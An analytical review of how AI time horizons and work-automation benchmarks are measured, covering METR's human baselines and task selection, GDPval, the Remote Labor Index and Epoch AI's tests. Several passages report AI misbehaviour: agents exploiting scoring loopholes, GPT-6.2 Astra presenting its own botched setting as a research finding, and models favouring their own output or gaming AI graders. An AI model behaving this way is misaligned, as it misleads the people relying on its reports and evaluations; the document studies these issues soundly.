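METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of successful attempts only. Suppose four baseliners try a task. Two finish, after 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two are still working when they reach the eight-hour limit. The task's human time is then √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours. But the other two would have needed more than eight hours, so the geometric mean for all four must be above (2 × 4.5 × 8 × 8)^(1/4) ≈ 4.9 hours. An agent that passes half of such tasks would get a horizon of three hours instead of about five or more.

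Failures are much less informative when people quit early. If the other two had got bored and stopped after 20 minutes, METR would know only that the task takes them longer than that. Kwa and colleagues left failures out partly because many seemed to have causes that would not affect an AI model. They accept that leaving them out makes human times too short, especially for long tasks, and that they may therefore have underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* expresses distrust of the timed baselines because people could drop a task that was going badly and mostly had to stop after eight hours.

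On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that estimates the size of this effect. It accounts for failed attempts and treats each human time as uncertain, particularly where METR had few successes or none. Including the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would raise Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 5 hours and 20 minutes in version 1.1 to roughly seven to eight hours.

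According to the reanalysis, horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's baseliners were all unusually slow or all unusually fast, by about as much as one person typically differs from another. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2 hours and 20 minutes to more than 12 hours.

Doubling times still moved by less than 10%, since an error that changes every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. But the growth rate would be wrong if the error grew or shrank with task length. METR tried to match people to suitable tasks, so the best baseliners may have received the hardest ones. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower group would need 16 hours for the longer tasks. Measured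 by the slower group's times, the horizon would have doubled every three months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss treats human times as exact, and explains that some of the raw data was unavailable there too.

### How far off a human time can be

METR has no timed human successes for some tasks. In the original study, researchers estimated how long these tasks take people from evidence such as trial runs and the times for similar tasks. Estimates matter most for the strongest models, since METR (2026) relied on them for all but five of the longest tasks in version 1.1.

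Barry measured the errors in both kinds of human time for METR's March 2026 note. Using tasks that several people had completed, he found that about 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length. A task that really takes two hours will therefore usually take a given baseliner between 40 minutes and six hours. The geometric mean of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length.

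He checked the estimates using tasks that METR had estimated first and timed later. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. At that level of accuracy, METR could easily estimate a 16-hour task at four hours or at 64.

These errors can inflate the time horizon, because the tasks with the highest estimates are disproportionately those that METR overestimated. An agent can get credit for a 30-hour task that would take a person ten hours. Barry estimated the effect by adding more random error to the human times, observing how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to times with no error. This reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. He stresses how uncertain the correction is. When he doubled the error in the data, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

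In a simpler check that does not depend on extrapolation, Barry capped every human time at eight hours, and recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%. Gross overestimates of human times on the longest tasks therefore can't account for most of the recent growth in horizons.

Barry did not include failed human attempts in these calculations, and including them would raise the horizon rather than lower it. If Opus 4.6's horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes rose by the 28% to 47% that ErnestScribbler found, it would be 10 to 11 hours, close to METR's published figure. The two corrections may not combine this simply, but they show that not all the known faults in the human data lead to overstated horizons for AI models.

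### Where the human and AI curves cross

A 50% horizon is based on how long people take to complete tasks, but not on how often they fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using both. It fits one success curve to the baseliners and another to the agent, and takes the task length at which the curves cross as the horizon. Up to that length, the agent is more reliable than the baseliners. The argument for this measure is that an AI model should not have to pass half of all very long tasks to count as human-level, because nobody has shown that people can.

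On METR's curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% horizon, t the task's human time and b the slope. Setting the agent's odds equal to people's gives the crossing point:

t = (h_A^(b_A) ÷ h_P^(b_P))^(1/(b_A − b_P)),

where A stands for the agent and P for people. GPT-5's curve starts above the human curve and falls more steeply. By METR's original figures, its 50% horizon was about 2.3 hours, but it stayed ahead of the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours.

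The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, so its result is unreliable when they are nearly equal. The baseliners have a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.55. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes in the original version and a slope of about 0.58. The two curves do not meet until 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If the human slope were 0.52 instead of 0.55, with the same 98-minute horizon, the curves would meet at about five million minutes, or nine years.

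The post also uses a stronger human baseline. On METR's curve, people pass about 22% of 16-hour tasks. The post assumes that better-motivated people would pass 50% of them but do no better than the baseliners on one-minute tasks. The success rates below follow from the published slopes and horizons.

| Human time | Baseliners | Claude Opus 4.5 | Better-motivated people (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
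| 10 minutes | 78% | 87% | 84% |
| 36 minutes | 63% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 47% | 62% | 68% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 7% | 11% | 30% |

With this stronger assumption about people, Claude Opus 4.5 falls behind them at 36 minutes, although its own results are unchanged. The assumption also changes how the models rank. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max crosses the measured human curve at 440 minutes, far sooner than Claude Opus 4.5, but crosses the stronger curve slightly later than Claude Opus 4.5, at 39 minutes.

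The post warns against drawing strong conclusions from the figure of 444 billion minutes and calls for better human baselines. It gives more weight to the trend, in which the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. It projects that models will overtake METR's baseliners at every task length in September 2026, and the stronger baseline by the end of that year.

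The human curve is a poor guide at these lengths. A person who has to stop after eight hours will rarely finish a 16-hour task, however skilled, so the 22% partly reflects METR's time limit. The comparison is more useful at lengths where people had time to finish. On two-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passes about 62% and the baseliners about 47%, and small changes in the slope of either curve hardly affect those figures.

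### A small sample from one network

Witkin objects mainly to the sample. The 286 successes average about three per HCAST task, many of them by the same people, and METR found most of those people through its staff. He argues that such a small group with connections to one organisation can't show how long software engineers in general would take, and that the benchmark is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

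In a January 2026 note, METR addresses several of these points without mentioning Witkin. It concedes that each task has few timed attempts, but reports that adding random errors to the human times made little difference to the trend. It also says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than the baseliners. Different conventions for calculating human times could change horizons by more than a quarter, and METR thinks it matters most to apply one convention consistently. Kwa and colleagues had already repeated their analysis using only the best or only the worst time for each task, and found the results largely unchanged.

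These answers defend the growth rate better than the length of any one horizon. Witkin is right that three people per task can't represent a profession. But Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, average engineers would take longer on the same tasks, and horizons measured against them would be longer, so in this respect the biased sample makes AI models look weaker than they are.

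METR has also pointed to similar trends on other benchmarks. In a comment on Transformer, the site that published his article, Witkin replies that these trends are not independent support. He argues that many of the benchmarks use annotators' guesses instead of timed attempts, that their tasks are no more realistic, and that AI companies train their models intensively for all of them.

### Newcomers and maintainers

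How fast a person completes a task depends on their familiarity with the code and tools as well as their skill. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison of contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code, one error took a maintainer five minutes to fix and a contractor 81. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The contractors had little context and had to learn unfamiliar tools before they could start. They took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but the comparison covered only four issues, and on one of these the contractor's work still needed changes before METR could use it.

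The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Judged by the maintainers' times, adding the comments was as easy as any issue in the set, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did not fully succeed in any of about 30 runs. But the agents and the contractors had different difficulties. The contractors had to look up tools and techniques that the models already knew, while the models struggled with the wider context of the code.

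Timing newcomers rather than insiders can change the trend in time horizons as well as their level. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners try four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two issues estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimated range. Unfamiliarity with the code added proportionally more time to the shortest jobs.

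As a result, the SWE-bench estimates shorten the horizons of weak models relative to those of strong ones. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 has a horizon of 51 minutes, compared with 39. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the underestimated human times may explain part of this difference.

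A human-equivalent time horizon therefore depends on which humans are timed. METR's page on time horizons defines task length as the time a human expert needs, meaning an expert in the field but not in the project. If a company's code slows newcomers as much as METR's did, a job that takes a contractor five hours would take one of the code's maintainers between 17 minutes and an hour.

METR designed most of its tasks to need little context, so the gap should be smaller on those. The gap matters more when someone uses a horizon to predict which of a company's jobs an agent could take over. This is one reason Kwa and colleagues chose a working month as the target for their forecast. New employees often start to be productive after about a month, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a project as they do, instead of being limited to tasks that need no background.

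## Which tasks are chosen, and what happens in other fields

A time horizon depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the people who set the human times. METR chose its tasks by judgement rather than at random from a list of all software work, and it acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

### The same models on revised tasks

When METR moved from version 1.0 to version 1.1 in January 2026, it re-estimated existing models' time horizons on a different set of tasks. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and revised 53 by changing the task, its human time or both. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes agents could exploit.

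On METR's revised task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For models released since 2024, the shorter doubling time means growth of about 17-fold a year instead of tenfold. The post *METR Time Horizons* described this faster estimate of AI progress as the most relevant news in the update. METR considers the revised set an improvement, so the new estimate may well be better. But the models themselves had not changed, so the difference is not evidence that AI progress had sped up.

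To check the effect of its new testing software, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and the new versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes with the new software, so the software may explain part of the fall for the November version of GPT-4. It can't explain the fall for the March version, which METR tested on the new tasks with the old software. METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

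METR reports that the new estimates generally lie within the old 95% intervals. This is a weak test, because those intervals show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share 155 tasks, about two thirds of the new set, although METR revised some of them. This overlap should make the estimates similar even if both sets are unrepresentative. If the shared tasks were identical and every task counted equally, average success rates on the two sets would typically differ by less than half as much as on two sets of the same sizes with no tasks in common. Even so, the new estimate for the November version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

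### Fourteen tasks that developers could train for

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours that year, and that the original set had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR first estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

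Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, in which players break into a test system. According to the post, Anthropic had probably been careful about training its models on such material because criminals could misuse the skill. If so, the 59-minute figure partly reflected the company's safety policy.

A developer could also use this dependence to raise its score. Descriptions of every HCAST task are public, and most of the tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or involve training machine learning models. A developer could buy or generate practice tasks on the same subjects without seeing METR's. The post does not claim that anyone has done this deliberately. Developers have commercial reasons to train for these subjects, and OpenAI has said that it does so for its Codex models. But a horizon that rises because of such training is little evidence of how well a model works on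 other subjects.

A small number of tasks can make a large difference to a model's time horizon. According to a comment on the post, GPT-5 had an average success rate of 70% on METR's tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 had 75%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. If all 170 tasks counted equally, that difference of five percentage points would be eight or nine tasks. By this rough measure, a model that went from passing half of the 14 tasks to passing all of them would nearly double its horizon.

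METR employees replied in the comments, speaking for themselves. One responded to the post's separate claim that fitting a logistic curve makes exponential growth almost inevitable. The employee fitted a different curve to each model's results, and the horizons still grew exponentially. METR's staff largely agree with the criticism of the choice of tasks. One of the original paper's authors put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his list of reasons people overrate the time horizon.

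In its January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could bias the results. Developers can also turn any automatically scored task into training material. To avoid overstating how well agents do real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than developers use in training, which it considers hard.

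Most models' time horizons hardly changed when METR left out its public tasks, so those models had probably gained little from seeing particular tasks in training. But the private tasks cover similar subjects, so practice on those subjects would raise scores on both public and private tasks.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Programming tasks alone would not have revealed either weakness.

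### Horizons outside METR's own tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the growth in horizons came only from METR's choice of tasks by looking for it in nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new experiments. In science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, as in METR's own tasks, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons doubled every two to six months. On OSWorld and on WebArena, a test of using websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. None of the fields showed growth levelling off.

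The short horizons on OSWorld may have been due mostly to inaccurate mouse clicks rather than the length of its tasks. METR reports that the benchmark's makers found such clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled. The best agents have since passed 90% of the tasks on the revised benchmark, so agents can catch up quickly in a field where they are far behind. They may be further behind in physical work. METR's January note estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

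The similar growth rates suggest that METR's trend is not limited to its own tasks, but the data behind them are rough. Thomas Kwa, who worked on both studies, estimated human times for one set of mathematics problems by trying 28 of them himself, and got 24 right. For competitive programming, he used the roughly 8, 20 and 40 minutes that easy, medium and hard problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR could not measure how quickly success fell with task length, so it assumed the same slope as on its own tasks.

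The nine benchmarks also don't rule out the explanation in *How to game the METR plot*. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train for them. METR expects all nine to be easier for models than real work in the same field. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, require skills that the benchmarks mostly don't test.

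Cybersecurity has its own sets of tasks with human times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, but the tasks are a greater source of uncertainty. AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt.

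AISI obtained that result with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, where tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It sets the limit so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest agents succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A cybersecurity horizon therefore also depends on how many tokens the evaluators allow the agent to use.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes another set of tasks, by the firm Lyptus Research. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a limit of two million tokens, compared with METR's 12 hours for software tasks.

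### When longer tasks are not harder

All these figures assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents. METR's 2025 study found that this assumption fails for questions about videos, where it used video length in place of human time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

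To check whether long videos simply contain a lot of irrelevant material, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that questions about long and short videos take about the same number of steps to answer. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs, because people can skip through a video. Human times might predict difficulty better, but METR could not find any.

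Price was no better as a measure of difficulty in a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI's o1 was not significantly less likely to complete expensive jobs than cheap ones, which surprised METR because the work resembles its own tasks. The link between human time and model success can also weaken as models improve. On a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict the failures of GPT-4 Turbo well, but not those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

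METR therefore treats the horizon as meaningless if, for most models, the odds of failure rise by less than 28% with each doubling of task length. Two hypothetical agents show why such a minimum is needed. Both start with a horizon of one hour, but the first agent's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer (a slope of 1 in METR's formula), while the second's barely falls (a slope of 0.1). An update then raises each agent's success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to 55%.

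| Human time | Steep curve, before | Steep curve, after | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 92% | 56% | 61% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 hours | 9% | 11% | 44% | 49% |
| **50% horizon** | **1 hour** | **1 hour 13 minutes** | **1 hour** | **7 hours 26 minutes** |

The second agent's horizon grows more than sevenfold, although its success rate rises by only about five percentage points at each task length. On tasks that take a person 7 hours and 26 minutes, its success rate rises from 45% to 50%. If the first agent's horizon grew by the same factor, its success rate would rise from 12% to 50% on those tasks and from 50% to 88% on one-hour tasks.

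A horizon is therefore informative only where longer tasks are reliably harder for the agent. By Nguyen and Fithian's test, a jump from one agent's horizon to another's is misleading if the two agents have nearly the same success rate at each of those two task lengths. METR's software tasks do get harder with length overall, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

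Many text-based tasks in ordinary jobs may not meet it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of what people do in each occupation. They kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and collected up to two concrete examples of each, for a total of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

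Five of 41 models attempted each example. People with experience of the work estimated how long it would take a person and rated the answers holistically from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits. The models reached that level 60% of the time. They did at least as well as an average worker 49.7% of the time, and better 27% of the time.

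Success hardly depended on task length. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from the 60% average. Each doubling of task length raised the odds of failure by about 8%, far less than METR's minimum of 28%. Mertens and colleagues found an equivalent figure of 38% when they analysed METR's data.

Because the curve is so flat, the horizon depends almost entirely on the success rate the evaluator chooses. The curve for all 41 models gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, a 60% horizon of just over three hours and a 70% horizon of about four minutes. The 100-hour figure clearly does not mean that these models, which include small and old ones, could replace a person for two and a half working weeks.

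Mertens and colleagues looked for reasons their curve is so much flatter than METR's. METR's set contains tasks of a few seconds, which models almost always pass, but leaving out the shortest tasks made little difference. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The link between task length and success varied by field, and was weak or absent in about half of the job families, including legal work. But even in computing and mathematical jobs, the curve was only slightly steeper than average. Mertens and colleagues think the most important reason may be that METR's tasks have more clearly determined answers.

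The test format may also have contributed. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. The models did not have to open files, use other programs or message colleagues. A job that takes a person several days may be much easier once someone else has gathered the facts. The results therefore describe models that write a single answer. The curve could be steeper for agents that have to find the information and do the work themselves.

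The flat curve also makes progress look very fast when measured by horizons. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task the models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. With a curve as steep as the one they fitted to METR's data, the same ten-point improvement would have given a doubling time of about 11 months. They warn that a nearly flat curve can produce an extremely short doubling time with almost no additional automation, and they prefer to track success rates at a fixed task length. By that measure, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

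## Finished work judged against a professional's: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In autumn 2025, two new benchmarks measured how often judges considered AI output at least as good as a professional's finished work. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval, which has tasks from 44 occupations, and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, which has freelance projects. Mertens and colleagues instead asked whether a manager could use an answer without edits, and an answer can meet that standard while still being worse than a professional's.

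### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) designed *GDPval* to cover a wide range of computer-based work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those with at least 60% digital tasks. People in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

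Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work that the professional produced in response. Tasks went through an average of five human reviews. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

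OpenAI's published results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Half of these tasks take five hours or less and the longest takes 100 hours, according to the professionals' estimates, which reviewers checked.

The graders work in the same occupation as the task's author. They see the request and the reference files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. For the first results, each model did every task three times and three graders judged each attempt. Despite the missing labels, graders could sometimes recognise a model's style, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

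Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly strong on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, so the ranking of the two models depends partly on how much graders care about presentation. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files, for example, contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues removed these by instructing the model to check its files, and the improved instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points.

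By February 2026, the best score had risen to 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That gain doesn't show how close either model comes to a professional.

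### What a tie is worth

The 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. The gap between them is about 3 percentage points if ties are counted with wins and about 10 if only wins are counted.

| Treatment of ties | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2, highest setting | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wins | 74% | 71% | 3 |
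| Count as half a win | 67% | 60.5% | 6.5 |
| Left out | 70% | 63% | 7 |
| Count as losses | 60% | 50% | 10 |

Counting ties as wins can also change which model ranks higher. If four of the second model's 29 losses per hundred comparisons had been ties, it would lead by 75% to 74% with ties counted as wins, but would still be ten points behind on wins alone.

How ties are counted also changes the score that means "equal to a professional". Suppose an agent is as good as the professionals and ties with them in 14% of comparisons. It wins half of the remaining 86%, so it scores 57% if ties count as wins and 43% if they count as losses. It scores 50% only if ties count as half or are left out. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% counted ties as wins, so it was further from parity than a comparison with 50% suggests. If one comparison in ten was a tie, parity would have been 55%.

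Brand and Burnham nevertheless prefer to count ties as wins, because on some tasks the professional's work leaves so little room for improvement that even an excellent agent could not win every time. Counting ties as wins makes sense for judging whether an agent's work could replace a professional's, but counting only wins is more suitable for judging whether it is better.

### The Remote Labor Index: projects that clients paid for

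For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. These freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. For each project, a freelancer supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work, and reported the hours it took and its price.

The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and just over $600. One of the longest took 60 hours and involved using photographs to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another took 30 hours, close to the average, and involved arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

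Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's, knowing which is which, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if they judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it, so ties count as wins here too. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of successes the automation rate.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5 completed four. Manus's six projects were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so its share by value was only 1.2%.

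### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one and 1.7% on the other

Different thresholds are one possible reason. GDPval graders decide which piece of work is better, so a usable report counts as a loss if the professional's is a little more helpful. Remote Labor Index evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work, so a complete and competent design can pass even if the freelancer's is slightly more polished.

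Merely acceptable work is less likely to meet GDPval's threshold than the Remote Labor Index's, so the difference in thresholds does not explain the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine a sample of GPT-5's losses on GDPval. These experts rated about 29% of them as unfit for use, including 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. They rated about half as acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and preferred GPT-5's work in the other 23%. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so fewer than one in five of its GDPval deliverables were unfit for use, whereas nearly all of its work on the Remote Labor Index failed.

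GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ mainly in the kind of work they include. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D work, partly because evaluators needed to inspect every result in a web browser. Across the agents tested on the Index, 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other deliverables, a house's appearance changed from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects and logos. They also included writing a report and programming an interactive chart, both of which resemble GDPval tasks.

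The Remote Labor Index's projects are also larger, with a median length of 11.5 hours. Models' win rates on GDPval were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell as tasks got longer, so the longer projects should produce lower scores even for similar work.

The test conditions widened the gap. Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents had only one hour per project and that little of the relevant software was installed. Programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux desktop that some agents used.

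Both benchmarks leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. The brief and files contain everything the agent needs, the agent can't question a client, and nobody asks for changes. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark, GDPx, around this weakness. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that in one task an agent has to find the facts about a company purchase in about 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of the tasks when GDPx appeared in November 2026, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The 12% can't be compared directly with GDPval's 74%, because GDPx does not compare the work with a professional's.

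### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

In November 2025, Mazeika told Tech Brew (2025) that agents could not yet automate people's jobs but that this could be very different in five years. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still 4% in February 2026, and Brand and Burnham expected the benchmark to last longer than GDPval. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on its high effort setting, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

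This is a rise from six projects to 99, out of 240. With a sample of 240, the choice of projects gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, far too small to explain the rise. But it makes the first ranking meaningless, because only one project separated Manus from the two agents tied for second.

Better test conditions probably account for little of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after more software was installed and the time limit was extended. Most of the improvement came with later models.

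The 41.3% automation rate applies to the benchmark's projects, not to freelance work as a whole. The benchmark covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that requires contact with a client or a team. The rate also counts a $50 project the same as a $10,000 one. If Fable 5.2 succeeded mostly on the cheaper projects, as Manus did, it automated less than 41.3% of the work by value.

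### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI held models to a stricter standard, the work it would expect from an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders checked the results by hand against a list of requirements. In the first round, published in October in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

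Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The missing third can also matter more than the rest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which could have misled someone who read only the write-up.

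In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

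Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. This is a lower standard than an employee's, because a contractor knows less about the organisation.

Models have passed none of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch AI chooses them. It removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. As long as it removes tasks that models can do, the results will understate how useful AI is to Epoch AI.

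### What judges notice and what they cost

Judges can assess work that no program could score adequately. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. A person who opens the files can also notice a fault that nobody anticipated, such as the second delivery charge on the web shop's invoice.

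Human grading takes a lot of time. GDPval needs 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model takes about a working year of specialists' time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spend an average of 11 minutes on each judgement, or about 137 hours per agent.

In eleven minutes, an evaluator can reject an empty file or a video that is far too short, but may not find a wrong measurement in good-looking building plans for a project that took a freelancer days. As agents improve, more of their faults will be hard to spot, and quick judgements could then overstate their success. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to disagree more as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

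The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the first tests, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were good, because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects without looking at them would also agree about 94% of the time. At Fable 5.2's success rate, random judgements would agree only about 52% of the time, so high agreement would now be good evidence of reliability. GDPval's lower figure of 71% covers many close comparisons, on which two competent people could reasonably disagree.

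An AI grader is much cheaper than human experts. OpenAI's agreed with experts on 66% of GDPval comparisons, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But its errors may differ from theirs. Human graders' disagreements tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while an AI grader that favours a certain style will favour it every time. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, but most of the user feedback he collected was negative.

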